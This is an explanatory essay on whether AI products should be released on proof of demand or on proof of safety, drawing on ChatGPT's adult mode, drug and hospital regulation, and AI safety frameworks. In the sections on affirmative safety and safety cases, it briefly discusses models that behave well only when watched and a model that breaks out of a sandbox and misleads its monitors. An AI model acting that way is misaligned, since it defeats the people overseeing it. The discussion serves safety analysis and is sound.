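# Releasing AI Products on Proof of Demand or on Proof of Safety

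## What it means to hold back a release

A company that has built an artificial intelligence product must decide when to release it and to whom. A release gate is a condition that the product must meet before more people get access. Some developers base the condition on demand, and release a product or widen access to it because people want it. Others base it on safety, and release the product once prior tests suggest that it will not do unacceptable harm. Many combine the two and widen access in steps while they watch the results. The choice of rule matters mainly when the two kinds of evidence conflict, as they did over a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI announced in October 2025 and had still not launched eleven months later.

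The feature was an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would write erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) cited evidence of demand. In a survey of 6,000 regular AI users, "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. By one estimate, adult AI platforms had increased their share of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users".

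The safety evidence was poor. OpenAI was relying on age-prediction software to keep children out. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put the software's error rate above 10%, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, put it at 12%. An adult mistaken for a child loses a feature and can prove their age some other way, while a child mistaken for an adult gets the explicit chat. OpenAI had told Nolan that it would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age, but that would not protect a child whom the software scores as clearly adult.

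OpenAI missed two target dates for allowing adult content in ChatGPT, the first in December 2025 and the second in early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date on 6 September.

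OpenAI had reasons besides safety to shelve ChatGPT's adult content feature, and nobody outside the company can tell which reason settled the matter. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported that in early March a spokesperson gave a reason based on demand, saying the feature was delayed for work that was "a higher priority for more users". Investors had also just seen Grok, a rival chatbot, generate illegal sexual images of children. But well before OpenAI shelved the feature, A Crítica recalls, it had said it would allow adult content only with mechanisms to verify age and keep minors out. In March it added a second safety condition, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026): it wanted research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision.

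### The two gates

A demand gate opens when people show that they want the product by signing up, using it or paying for it. An evidence gate opens when tests and arguments show, before release, that the risk is acceptable.

Demand gates come from ordinary product development, where the usual danger is waste. In *Build the Right It*, Savoia (2019), who was Google's first engineering director, starts from the premise that at least 80% of innovations fail even when competently executed. He advises developers to find out whether anyone will care about a product before building it. This advice protects the developer's time and money but doesn't address injury.

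An evidence gate requires more steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes its members' process. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would make a model intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. One such capability is giving people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer then runs structured tests, called evaluations, to see whether the model has the capability. A designated person with the authority to stop the release then decides whether it goes ahead and takes formal responsibility for any remaining risk, which can be acceptable without being zero. If no one set a limit in advance, or no one has the authority to stop the release, the evaluations cannot serve as a gate.

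"Let demand decide" can describe two different policies. Under the weak version, a developer launches the product, sees who uses it, and expands whatever catches on. This holds nothing back at the start, since the first users get the product before anyone has shown that they want it. Under the strict version, the developer must show demand before a general release, in which anyone who signs up or pays can get access. The weak version would have allowed adult mode to launch on the day it was ready. It is less certain that the strict version would have, because Nolan's figures concerned other companies' products and a survey category broad enough to include therapy, and neither is evidence that people would use or pay for this feature in ChatGPT.

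### What it takes to show demand

Demand signals differ in how much they prove and in how many people must have the product before the developer can collect them. Interviews and surveys need no product, but they prove little. Marketing researchers call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they really pay "hypothetical bias", and the problem is common enough that Schmidt and Bijmolt could pool 77 studies of it in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. In *Skin in the Game* (2019), Savoia gives opinions no weight and tells entrepreneurs to count only data that required the customer to give something up. His scale, reproduced on the website Business of Story, gives no points for a survey answer or a focus group, 1 for a valid email address, 2 for a phone number, 10 for ten minutes of someone's time, and the most for money.

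A waiting list is therefore slightly better evidence of demand than a survey, and a pre-order is better than either. Kromatic's *4.4.13 Value Proposition Test*, a handbook page for people testing business ideas, places pre-sales after interviews or a "fake door" test, in which the developer advertises a product that does not exist yet and counts how many people try to get it. A developer can gather all of these signals without exposing anyone to the product. Savoia's favourite example is IBM, which tested the market for speech-to-text software before anyone could build it.

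From there on, people have to use the product. In a paid pilot, one or a few customers use it in their own work, which may expose a dozen people or several thousand to it, including some who never agreed to the pilot. An A/B test reaches more people. The developer splits users at random, giving one group the new version and leaving the other with the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that the developer can then attribute any difference in outcome to the new feature.

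When an A/B test gives a fraction *q* of users the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is one half. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, call this the point of maximum power. At 5% of users, the variance is about five times as large as at 50%. LinkedIn, where the three worked, ran more than 5,000 experiments a year and usually started each one with a small share of users to limit any damage. Xu and colleagues tell their teams not to base the launch decision on those early steps, because the results are less precise than when half the users have the new version.

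They also show that a small test can cost more than a large one. If a change cuts revenue by 1%, a test on 10% of users could run for two weeks without detecting the loss, and would cost more than a test on 50% of users that found it in two days. This reasoning suits a small loss spread over many users much better than a rare and severe injury, since going from 10% to 50% of users exposes five times as many people to that injury each day.

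Measuring retention, whether people keep coming back, requires the most exposure of all. A single day's result over-represents heavy users, and interest in a redesigned page often fades, so Xu and colleagues recommend running a test at maximum statistical power for at least a full week. To learn whether an effect lasts, LinkedIn sometimes withholds a new feature from about 5% of users for more than a month while the other 95% have it. Some demand forms only after a launch. Nolan reported that almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it in 2025. A waiting list could not have measured this attachment, because people formed it by using the model.

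A developer cannot meet a strict requirement for proof of demand entirely before release. It can hold back *general* release until it has pre-orders, a successful pilot and a good A/B test, but the pilot and the test both require giving the product to some people.

### What it takes to show safety

Developers can gather safety evidence in the same order. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, expose nobody to the product. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can complete a mostly benchmark-based assessment within days, often by checking whether a new model scores below an older one they have already judged safe. The Forum also concedes that benchmarks are often only indirectly related to real-world harm.

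In red-teaming, a small number of experts, usually under contract, try to make the system fail by simulating an attack or deliberately misusing it. Developers sometimes give them a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, reasoning that a determined attacker would get around the refusals anyway. According to the Forum, testing for the specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if testers find something worrying.

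In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test the model. They may run the same tests the developer would, but they do not have the same reason to want a particular result.

Simulations come closer to real use. The Forum describes one that tests whether a model helps novices with a biological attack. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the main steps, some with the model and others with only ordinary resources, and evaluators compare how many in each group succeed. The Forum calls such simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also extremely resource-intensive, so a developer may not be able to run one for every model.

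Limited trials with real users come last, such as early access for trusted partners, a low cap on how much anyone can use the model, or a controlled experiment comparing two versions (an A/B test). The A/B test appears in both rankings and can produce evidence of both demand and safety, if the developer records both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's sequence as offline evaluations, hands-on checks by staff, safety evaluations with red-teaming for its most advanced models, and then an A/B test on a small number of users. The measures it names for the A/B test are thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, which mostly measure demand.

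The two rankings do differ in how much evidence a developer can gather before the public is involved. Red-teamers and paid volunteers can stand in for attackers, so evidence about deliberate misuse can be fairly strong before launch, but they are poor substitutes for a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for six months. OpenAI wrote in the same document that the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though it also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

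### The steps of access

A developer can hold a model back at any of several steps between training and the widest possible release. The first is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released outside the company. Outsiders see little of this step. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points to non-public reports on internal use that developers owe regulators under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, and argues that the public should get more information. A check made only before outside release comes too late to prevent harm done during testing or internal use.

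The next step is limited access for chosen testers, partners or pilot customers, followed by general release. At both steps the model normally runs on servers that the developer controls, whether people use it through an app or call it from other software through a programming interface. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the developer can then watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests and withdraw access, although it cannot fully prevent people from sharing their logins.

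The last step is to release open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. The developer gives up control of the model, because it cannot recall the parameters afterwards and users can remove the safety filters. This step does not necessarily reach more people than the one before, since a chatbot open to everyone may have hundreds of millions of users and a published model only a few hundred downloads. Developers sometimes lose control without deciding to. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

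Solaiman counts staged release as one of six levels of access, between fully closed and hosted. It is easier to think of it as a way of moving from level to level, where each decision depends on what the previous step showed. The hope is to find problems while few people are exposed to them. The developer normally makes these decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that the main proposals for graded access leave them to developers, and proposes that regulators make them instead.

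### Four possible rules

A developer can require proof of demand before releasing a product, proof of safety, both or neither. The two requirements lead to different decisions when people want a product that fails its safety tests, or when a product passes the tests but nobody wants it.

| Rule for general release | Wanted, but fails safety tests | Safe, but unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand only | Release | Hold back |
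| Evidence only | Hold back | Release |
| Both | Hold back | Hold back |
| Neither | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

The "neither" rule is less unusual than it looks. A company follows it when it launches because a rival did or because it has promised a date. A company with a weak demand gate also follows it until it has usage figures to act on.

A developer that requires proof of both demand and safety has to decide which to test first. A paid pilot or an A/B test is a small release, and the people in it face whatever risk the product carries. If the developer tests demand first, it exposes them to that risk without safety evidence. To apply both rules consistently, it needs enough safety evidence for a pilot of 500 people before it runs the pilot, and enough for half its users before it runs the A/B test at full statistical power.

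## The case for letting demand decide

The case for letting demand decide starts from Hayek's (1945) argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planner can run an economy well, because much of what the planner would have to know is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Hayek thought that almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and that it does good only if they make the decisions that depend on it.

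Users of AI products will find uses the developer never thought of. A nurse may discover that a chatbot is good at turning her notes into a handover. A committee that released only products it saw a need for might have kept the chatbot from her.

Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he objected to treating that as the only kind of knowledge. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a scientific question, and the nurse's experience doesn't help answer it, so his argument is much stronger on what is useful than on what is dangerous.

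### Finding out cheaply

Eric Ries, a co-founder of the online chat company IMVU, gave startups a way to learn what users want without spending much. In *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2024), he advises companies to release the smallest set of features they can, then add others gradually. For most founders, he says, this means a product about an eighth as robust as they would like. Early customers may not notice what is missing.

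Ries had made the opposite mistake at IMVU. In a passage from his book that Derek Sivers quotes on his website, he recalls months of adding features and fixing bugs while the company's strategy was wrong, and asks whether he could have found that out sooner. Under the "lean thinking" he adopted, any work that doesn't benefit the customer is waste.

Safety testing can be waste in this sense too. If at least 80% of innovations fail, as Savoia assumes, and all products cost the same to test, a developer that tests each one thoroughly before finding out whether anyone wants it spends at least 80% of its testing budget on failures. It could instead spend that money on testing the few products that catch on. But then the first users of every product go without the tests. That was tolerable at IMVU, where the main risk to early users was that the chat program would crash.

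Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, addresses a question that Hayek and Ries leave open, which is who has to prove what when someone objects to a release. Under the principle of "permissionless innovation", a developer may release a product by default, and anyone who wants to stop it must make a compelling case that it would do serious harm. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way, which is normal for a new product. The product then goes ahead if critics have to prove harm, but waits if the developer has to prove safety.

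In testimony on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to keep this approach for AI. He called it America's "winning model", said that Europe had wrecked its digital sector by over-regulating it, and complained that US legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had made a similar argument at an AI summit in Paris that February, saying that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Thierer's comparison with Europe is weaker than he suggests, because he does not separate the effect of regulation from the effects of Europe having less venture capital and a market split by language.

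Permissionless innovation is also a rule for governments more than for developers. A company that is free to launch may still choose to test its product for a year. The principle supports only the weak version of a demand gate, in which the developer launches first, because a company that needs no permission doesn't have to prove demand either.

### Releasing early and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can release a product early, with known bugs, and invest in fixing it afterwards. The company pays to write a patch once, however many customers install it, because copying the patch costs almost nothing. In the model, a company with a larger market therefore has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch later.

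A simplified version shows why, using invented numbers and not the paper's own equations. Suppose that waiting until the faults are fixed would cost each buyer $5 worth of use, while releasing now would cost each buyer $2 in trouble before the patch arrives. Suppose also that fixing the faults after release costs the seller $300,000 more than fixing them beforehand, and that the seller can charge for whatever value its buyers get. With *N* buyers, early release pays when

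*N* × ($5 − $2) > $300,000

which means more than 100,000 buyers. With 10,000 buyers, early release creates only $30,000 in value, and the seller should wait. With a million buyers it creates $3 million. A carmaker gets no such advantage from size, because it has to pay for the repair of every car it recalls.

Arora and colleagues also conclude that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The monopolist's high price keeps away some people who would have benefited, and it rarely collects the full $3 even from those who buy. The patch costs the same regardless, so the monopolist sometimes waits when society as a whole would gain from an early release.

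Arora, Caulkins and Telang's 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm makes up for them with earlier access and more investment in patches.

A hosted chatbot fits this model well. It may have hundreds of millions of users, and the developer can update it for all of them at once from its own servers. If its faults are like ordinary software bugs, delaying release for a long time to remove them could leave everyone worse off.

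### Holding back what nobody wants

None of this is a reason to make a developer prove demand before general release. The argument for that stricter rule is that a product nobody wants has no benefit, so even a tiny risk from releasing it is not worth taking. A developer with only an evidence gate would still release such a product if its tests came back clean.

Requiring several thousand people to sign up or pay before release would keep out risks with almost no benefit to set against them. Low demand mostly limits harm to users, but some other risks do not shrink with the number of satisfied customers. If 40 people download a model and one of them wants to use it for fraud, the other 39 do nothing to reduce the danger. The requirement would also stop a company from switching on an unwanted feature for everyone who already has its app and then counting them all as users.

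Norway applied a related rule to medicines from 1941 until the start of 1994. In *Less Is More*, Hobæk and Lie (2019) reconstruct its history from the health authorities' archives. A company had to show that its drug was not only safe and effective but also "medically justified and needed". The drug had to do something that drugs already on the market did not, or do the same thing better or more cheaply. The law never defined need, and the health director made sure that the guidelines didn't either, so that he and his advisers could decide case by case.

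Norwegian officials first considered whether a drug was needed. If they found no need, they did not evaluate it further, which left them more time for important drugs (Brooks and Geyer, 2016, *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause*). Between 1981 and 1983 they rejected about 40% of applications. The need clause played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. Norway ended up with around 2,200 products on the market, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000.

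The best evidence for the rule concerns two drugs, benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, which other countries approved and then withdrew because of adverse effects. Neither reached the Norwegian market, and Brooks and Geyer report that some observers credit the country's strict conditions. A drug that adds nothing to existing treatment still has any side effects the trials missed, so patients lose little if officials refuse it. Evaluations of the rule also found no significant delay for therapeutically important drugs.

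It is hard to say how much of Norway's record the clause explains. Doctors could apply for a special licence to use an unapproved drug, and officials granted 16,000 in 1977 and refused very few. Brooks and Geyer suggest that Norway may have been free-riding on neighbours with looser rules. Those Nordic neighbours also had short lists of drugs, even though they had no explicit need clause.

Norway gave up the clause to enter the European single market, and the effect was smaller than the clause's supporters feared. In *Norway's National Drug Policy*, Andrew, Joldal and Tomson expected the number of products to rise to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years. Brooks and Geyer found steady growth with no jump, and drug spending stayed low. Officials did approve more near-copies of existing drugs. But by then hospitals' own lists and reimbursement decisions determined which drugs doctors used,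 and Norway changed its price rules in the same period. The clause may have mattered a good deal before these other controls replaced it.

### Proof of need for hospitals

American states have required proof of need from hospitals for even longer, with worse results. Under a certificate-of-need law, a health care provider must get approval from a state planning agency before opening or expanding a facility or buying certain equipment. New York began restricting hospital construction in 1964. In 1975, Congress pushed the other states to follow by threatening to withhold federal funds. It hoped to cut costs and wasteful duplication while improving quality and access. Congress abandoned the policy in 1986, but 35 states still had such laws in January 2024.

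Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, reviewed 128 papers on the laws' effects and found "overwhelming" evidence that they do not achieve their purpose. He concludes that, on balance, they increase spending, reduce access and undermine quality. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2025), in *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals*, are more cautious. They had a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer, but they still find that quality stays the same or gets worse under the laws. They also find strong evidence that the laws keep out competitors and mixed evidence on prices.

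Much of this research compares states that have the laws with states that don't, but those states differ in many other ways. Courtemanche and Garuccio give more weight to studies that follow states as they change their laws, or that compare places on either side of a state border. One border study found that heart attack deaths rose by 6 to 10% three years after a state adopted a certificate-of-need law, though its data end in 1982. Another study followed six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres. The number of centres per head rose by more than 40%, and by more than 90% in rural areas, without the rural hospital closures that defenders of the laws had predicted.

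One result supports the laws' defenders. Elderly and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, were less likely to get a medical scan if they lived on the regulated side of a border, and the difference came from low-value scans. A test of need should have this effect, but one result about scans can't justify the policy as a whole.

Part of the trouble may be that most of these states let existing providers object to a newcomer's application. Between January 2019 and May 2023, Kentucky denied 57% of the applications that someone opposed after they went to formal review, and 16% of the unopposed ones. Opposed applications also took longer, averaging 10.2 months against 5.4. The figures don't prove that objections caused the denials, because competitors may have opposed the weakest applications, but they still had an obvious motive to object.

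In both regimes officials decided what people needed, so neither was really a demand gate. By 1979 Norway had refused at least ten new cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that doctors elsewhere prescribed widely. Those drugs would easily have passed a test of demand. Hayek's objection to planners applies to both the Norwegian health director and the state hospital agencies. A developer that has to find 5,000 paying customers, by contrast, does not have to persuade any official that they need the product, and its rivals get no hearing at which to object. The hospital studies are therefore a good reason not to let a panel rule on need, but they are weak evidence about a rule that leaves the question to buyers.

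### When the case holds

The case for releasing whatever people want depends on three conditions, and changing the numbers in the software example shows why each one matters.

Strong sales are a sign that a release was a good idea only if users can perceive the harm. Suppose the faults cost each buyer $8 instead of $2, but buyers don't notice, perhaps because the harm is slightly worse decisions about their health. They will still pay as if the early product were worth $5 to them. With a million buyers, the seller sees $5 million in value and releases at once, while the buyers end up $3 million worse off.

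Users must also bear the harm themselves. If the $8 falls on other people, buyers may know about it and buy anyway, and the seller has no financial reason to count it unless the law makes the seller pay. A large market, which made early release more attractive in the example, now makes it more harmful, because each additional buyer adds $8 of damage for $5 of benefit.

The developer must also be able to fix or withdraw the product before the harm grows. The $2 was small only because a patch ended the trouble. Even ordinary software doesn't always meet this condition. August, Dao and Kim recall that Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed it.

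A writing assistant that makes clumsy suggestions meets all three conditions. The writer sees the bad sentence, suffers any embarrassment it causes, and gets better suggestions when the developer updates the model. Antibiotics meet none of them. A patient who takes a broad-spectrum drug for a mild infection may recover and notice nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the resistant bacteria that the drug encourages may infect someone else, and withdrawing the drug does not get rid of them. Norwegian officials were already worried about resistance in the late 1940s, when companies wanted to sell penicillin pastilles. A Danish doctor they consulted warned against "a population uncritically munching penicillin", which is what strong demand for the pastilles would have meant.

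## The case for requiring safety evidence first

Someone has to check for harms that don't appear in sales figures before a product is released, and the developer is the obvious choice. It creates the risk, knows more about the product than anyone else, and can test it before anyone outside the company uses it. If critics had to prove harm, as Thierer proposes, they would often have to start after the launch, without the developer's test results.

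Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit new drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review and get its agreement before selling them. Congress introduced the requirement after an untested solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine how much of the FDA's system could apply to general-purpose AI models. A former FDA chief counsel said one advantage of making companies demonstrate safety is that "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". If the agency had to prove danger instead, a company would do better to tell it as little as possible.

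Money gives another reason for a requirement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new product has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, and that testing has an even chance of finding the fault in time. On average, testing then prevents

0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $10 million

of harm, and it is worth doing if the tests and the delay cost less than that. But a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will value the tests at $1 million. If they cost $3 million, it will skip them, although they would have left everyone together $7 million better off. A rule that made the developer pay for all the harm afterwards would also fix this, provided that the developer could afford a bill for $1 billion.

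### Affirmative safety

If a safety requirement is weak, a company can meet it by running a few tests and finding nothing alarming. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter one. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to make a positive case that its activities keep each risk below its limit. Nuclear regulators already work this way. A reactor designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

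For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest probability limits such as 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these numbers only as illustrations and don't give a period, though a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is quite different from the same limit per model.

No developer could establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 by testing alone. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, all resembling real use. To claim a risk that low, the developer has to understand why the system behaves as it does. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger disaster that the space shuttle's earlier successful flights did not guarantee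 safety while engineers did not fully understand the erosion they kept finding.

AI developers mostly lack this understanding. A model might behave well only when it infers that someone is watching, so two models can give identical answers for different reasons. Wasil and colleagues propose testing whether a developer could tell such models apart. The developer would receive a set of models, some trained to deceive, and would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings, using only cases in which all the models gave the same output. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from research on models' internal mechanisms that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety, but they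 concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

Taken literally, their standard would stop all development above that line for as long as the research takes. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe may find this reasonable, but it is a far stronger policy than requiring tests before a launch, and its supporters need to defend it as one. A milder version would require the developer to show only that the next step of access is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that an affirmative standard could encourage developers to release models in phases.

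### One gate, step by step

Developers' current release checks require less than affirmative safety. One example is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework by August 2026, when the company said its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

OpenAI starts by setting capability thresholds. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up new routes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected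 targets with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI then runs evaluations to see whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, it reported that preliminary results for an upcoming model called Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for a final answer, so at this stage it treated an ambiguous result as a reason for caution.

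OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability. If the capability is Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to Help Net Security, the company tested Astra in isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and monitored it for risky actions. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before release.

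Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to leave the risks "sufficiently minimized". Wasil and colleagues would have the regulator set a number for acceptable risk. Without one, two careful people could apply the standard correctly to the same test results and still disagree about whether the model passes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's management makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, adds that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research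 to internal deployment, and another before it goes to outside users.

A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The restrictions on Astra provide part of that response. Miotti and Wasil make a more basic complaint, that threshold frameworks in general reverse the burden of proof. The developer may keep building more powerful models until a test reveals danger. If the test misses a dangerous capability, the model passes without anyone having argued that it is safe.

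### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to close that gap. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK present safety evidence in this form, and sets out how AI developers could do the same. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases too.

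ChatGPT's shelved adult mode can show how one fits together. Suppose OpenAI claimed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 users under 18 would get explicit chats. Its argument is that a child would have to get past the age-prediction software and then past a check of an identity document. For evidence, it has a test in which the software took 12% of children for adults, borrowing the error rate in the press reports, and another in which 0.5% of children got through the document check, which is an invented figure. The share of children who get past both is then

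0.12 × 0.005 = 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

A reviewer could defeat this case without disputing either test. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the barriers fail independently. But the children who fool the software are probably 16 or 17 for the most part, and they are also the most likely to have an older sibling's driving licence. If 5% of the children who fool the software also pass the document check, the answer becomes

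0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006

or 6 in 1,000, six times the limit. OpenAI would have to test both barriers on the same children, or find one that works as well on a 17-year-old as on a 12-year-old.

The objection applies to much more serious cases. OpenAI says it puts four layers of protection around its frontier models so that if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. A model capable enough to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) may also be better than average at misleading the software that monitors it. A safety case that treated these two failures as unrelated would understate the combined risk.

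A safety case also covers only the use it describes. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended. Once customers have the model on their own computers, the argument for safety has to depend more on the model's behavior, so the case written for the laboratory no longer applies.

If the same company writes and approves a safety case, nobody may try very hard to find flaws in it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments could eventually require a safety case before the largest training runs, and approval before release. Under what he calls "release gate regulation", officials would decide whether to approve a model based on independent tests. If the results were not good enough, officials could demand more tests, more safeguards or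 further training.

### How far the drug comparison holds

The FDA is the best-known regulator that requires safety evidence first, but its methods are hard to apply to AI models. Before a trial starts, the FDA and the company agree on endpoints, the outcomes that the trial has to show. For a heart stent, an endpoint could be a percentage reduction in major cardiac events. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a model that people use for tax questions, programming and companionship. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency, then setting thresholds as regulators learn what to measure.

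A pill also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a hosted model at any time, and other companies build it into products for hospitals or schools, where new faults may appear. If every change needed full approval, developers would hesitate to fix problems. But letting small changes skip full approval is also risky. The FDA has a faster route for medical devices that resemble approved ones, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, devices can drift over several generations from the use that the agency originally approved. AI models could drift in a similar way if developers clear each new model by comparing it with an older one.

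The lack of a controlled trial is a problem for catastrophic risks, since no one can give a model to some terrorists, withhold it from others and compare the results. The closest substitute is the Frontier Model Forum's simulation with novices. The objection that controlled trials are unavailable is much weaker for everyday harms. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health "with cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". Developers could measure distress or dependence in the A/B tests they already run, although some effects would take months to appear.

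Even with good tests, an AI regulator would face practical difficulties. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* lists four: deciding what counts as the AI market, giving the regulator enough power over it, surviving legal challenges to that power, and keeping industry from capturing the agency. Industry has captured the FDA to some degree. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that over a five-year period, about a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, and that the agency regularly waived its rule against their participation because it needed their expertise.

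### Auditing models like aircraft

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models should go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do. He says the government should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

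Amodei had previously supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He says he changed his mind because the risks had become clear, above all when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to cybersecurity. He still accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and illustrates it with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He writes that a rigid list of requirements can miss some of the biggest risks while requirements that hardly matter take up 95% of the effort.

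Audits would address part of the objection to drug-style approval. An inspector can examine an aircraft's design and test its parts without a control group of uninspected aircraft, and can inspect it again after the manufacturer changes something. The testers could also be private. Amodei would let the government license them, and *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, accepts private testers if the government approves them and always keeps the authority to act itself.

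Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, released with the essay. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small start-ups, which addresses much of the worry that only large companies can afford to comply. Each covered developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in it, give that evaluator its most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and let the evaluator publish any disagreement. Anthropic worries that companies will go "evaluator shopping" for the least demanding evaluator, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

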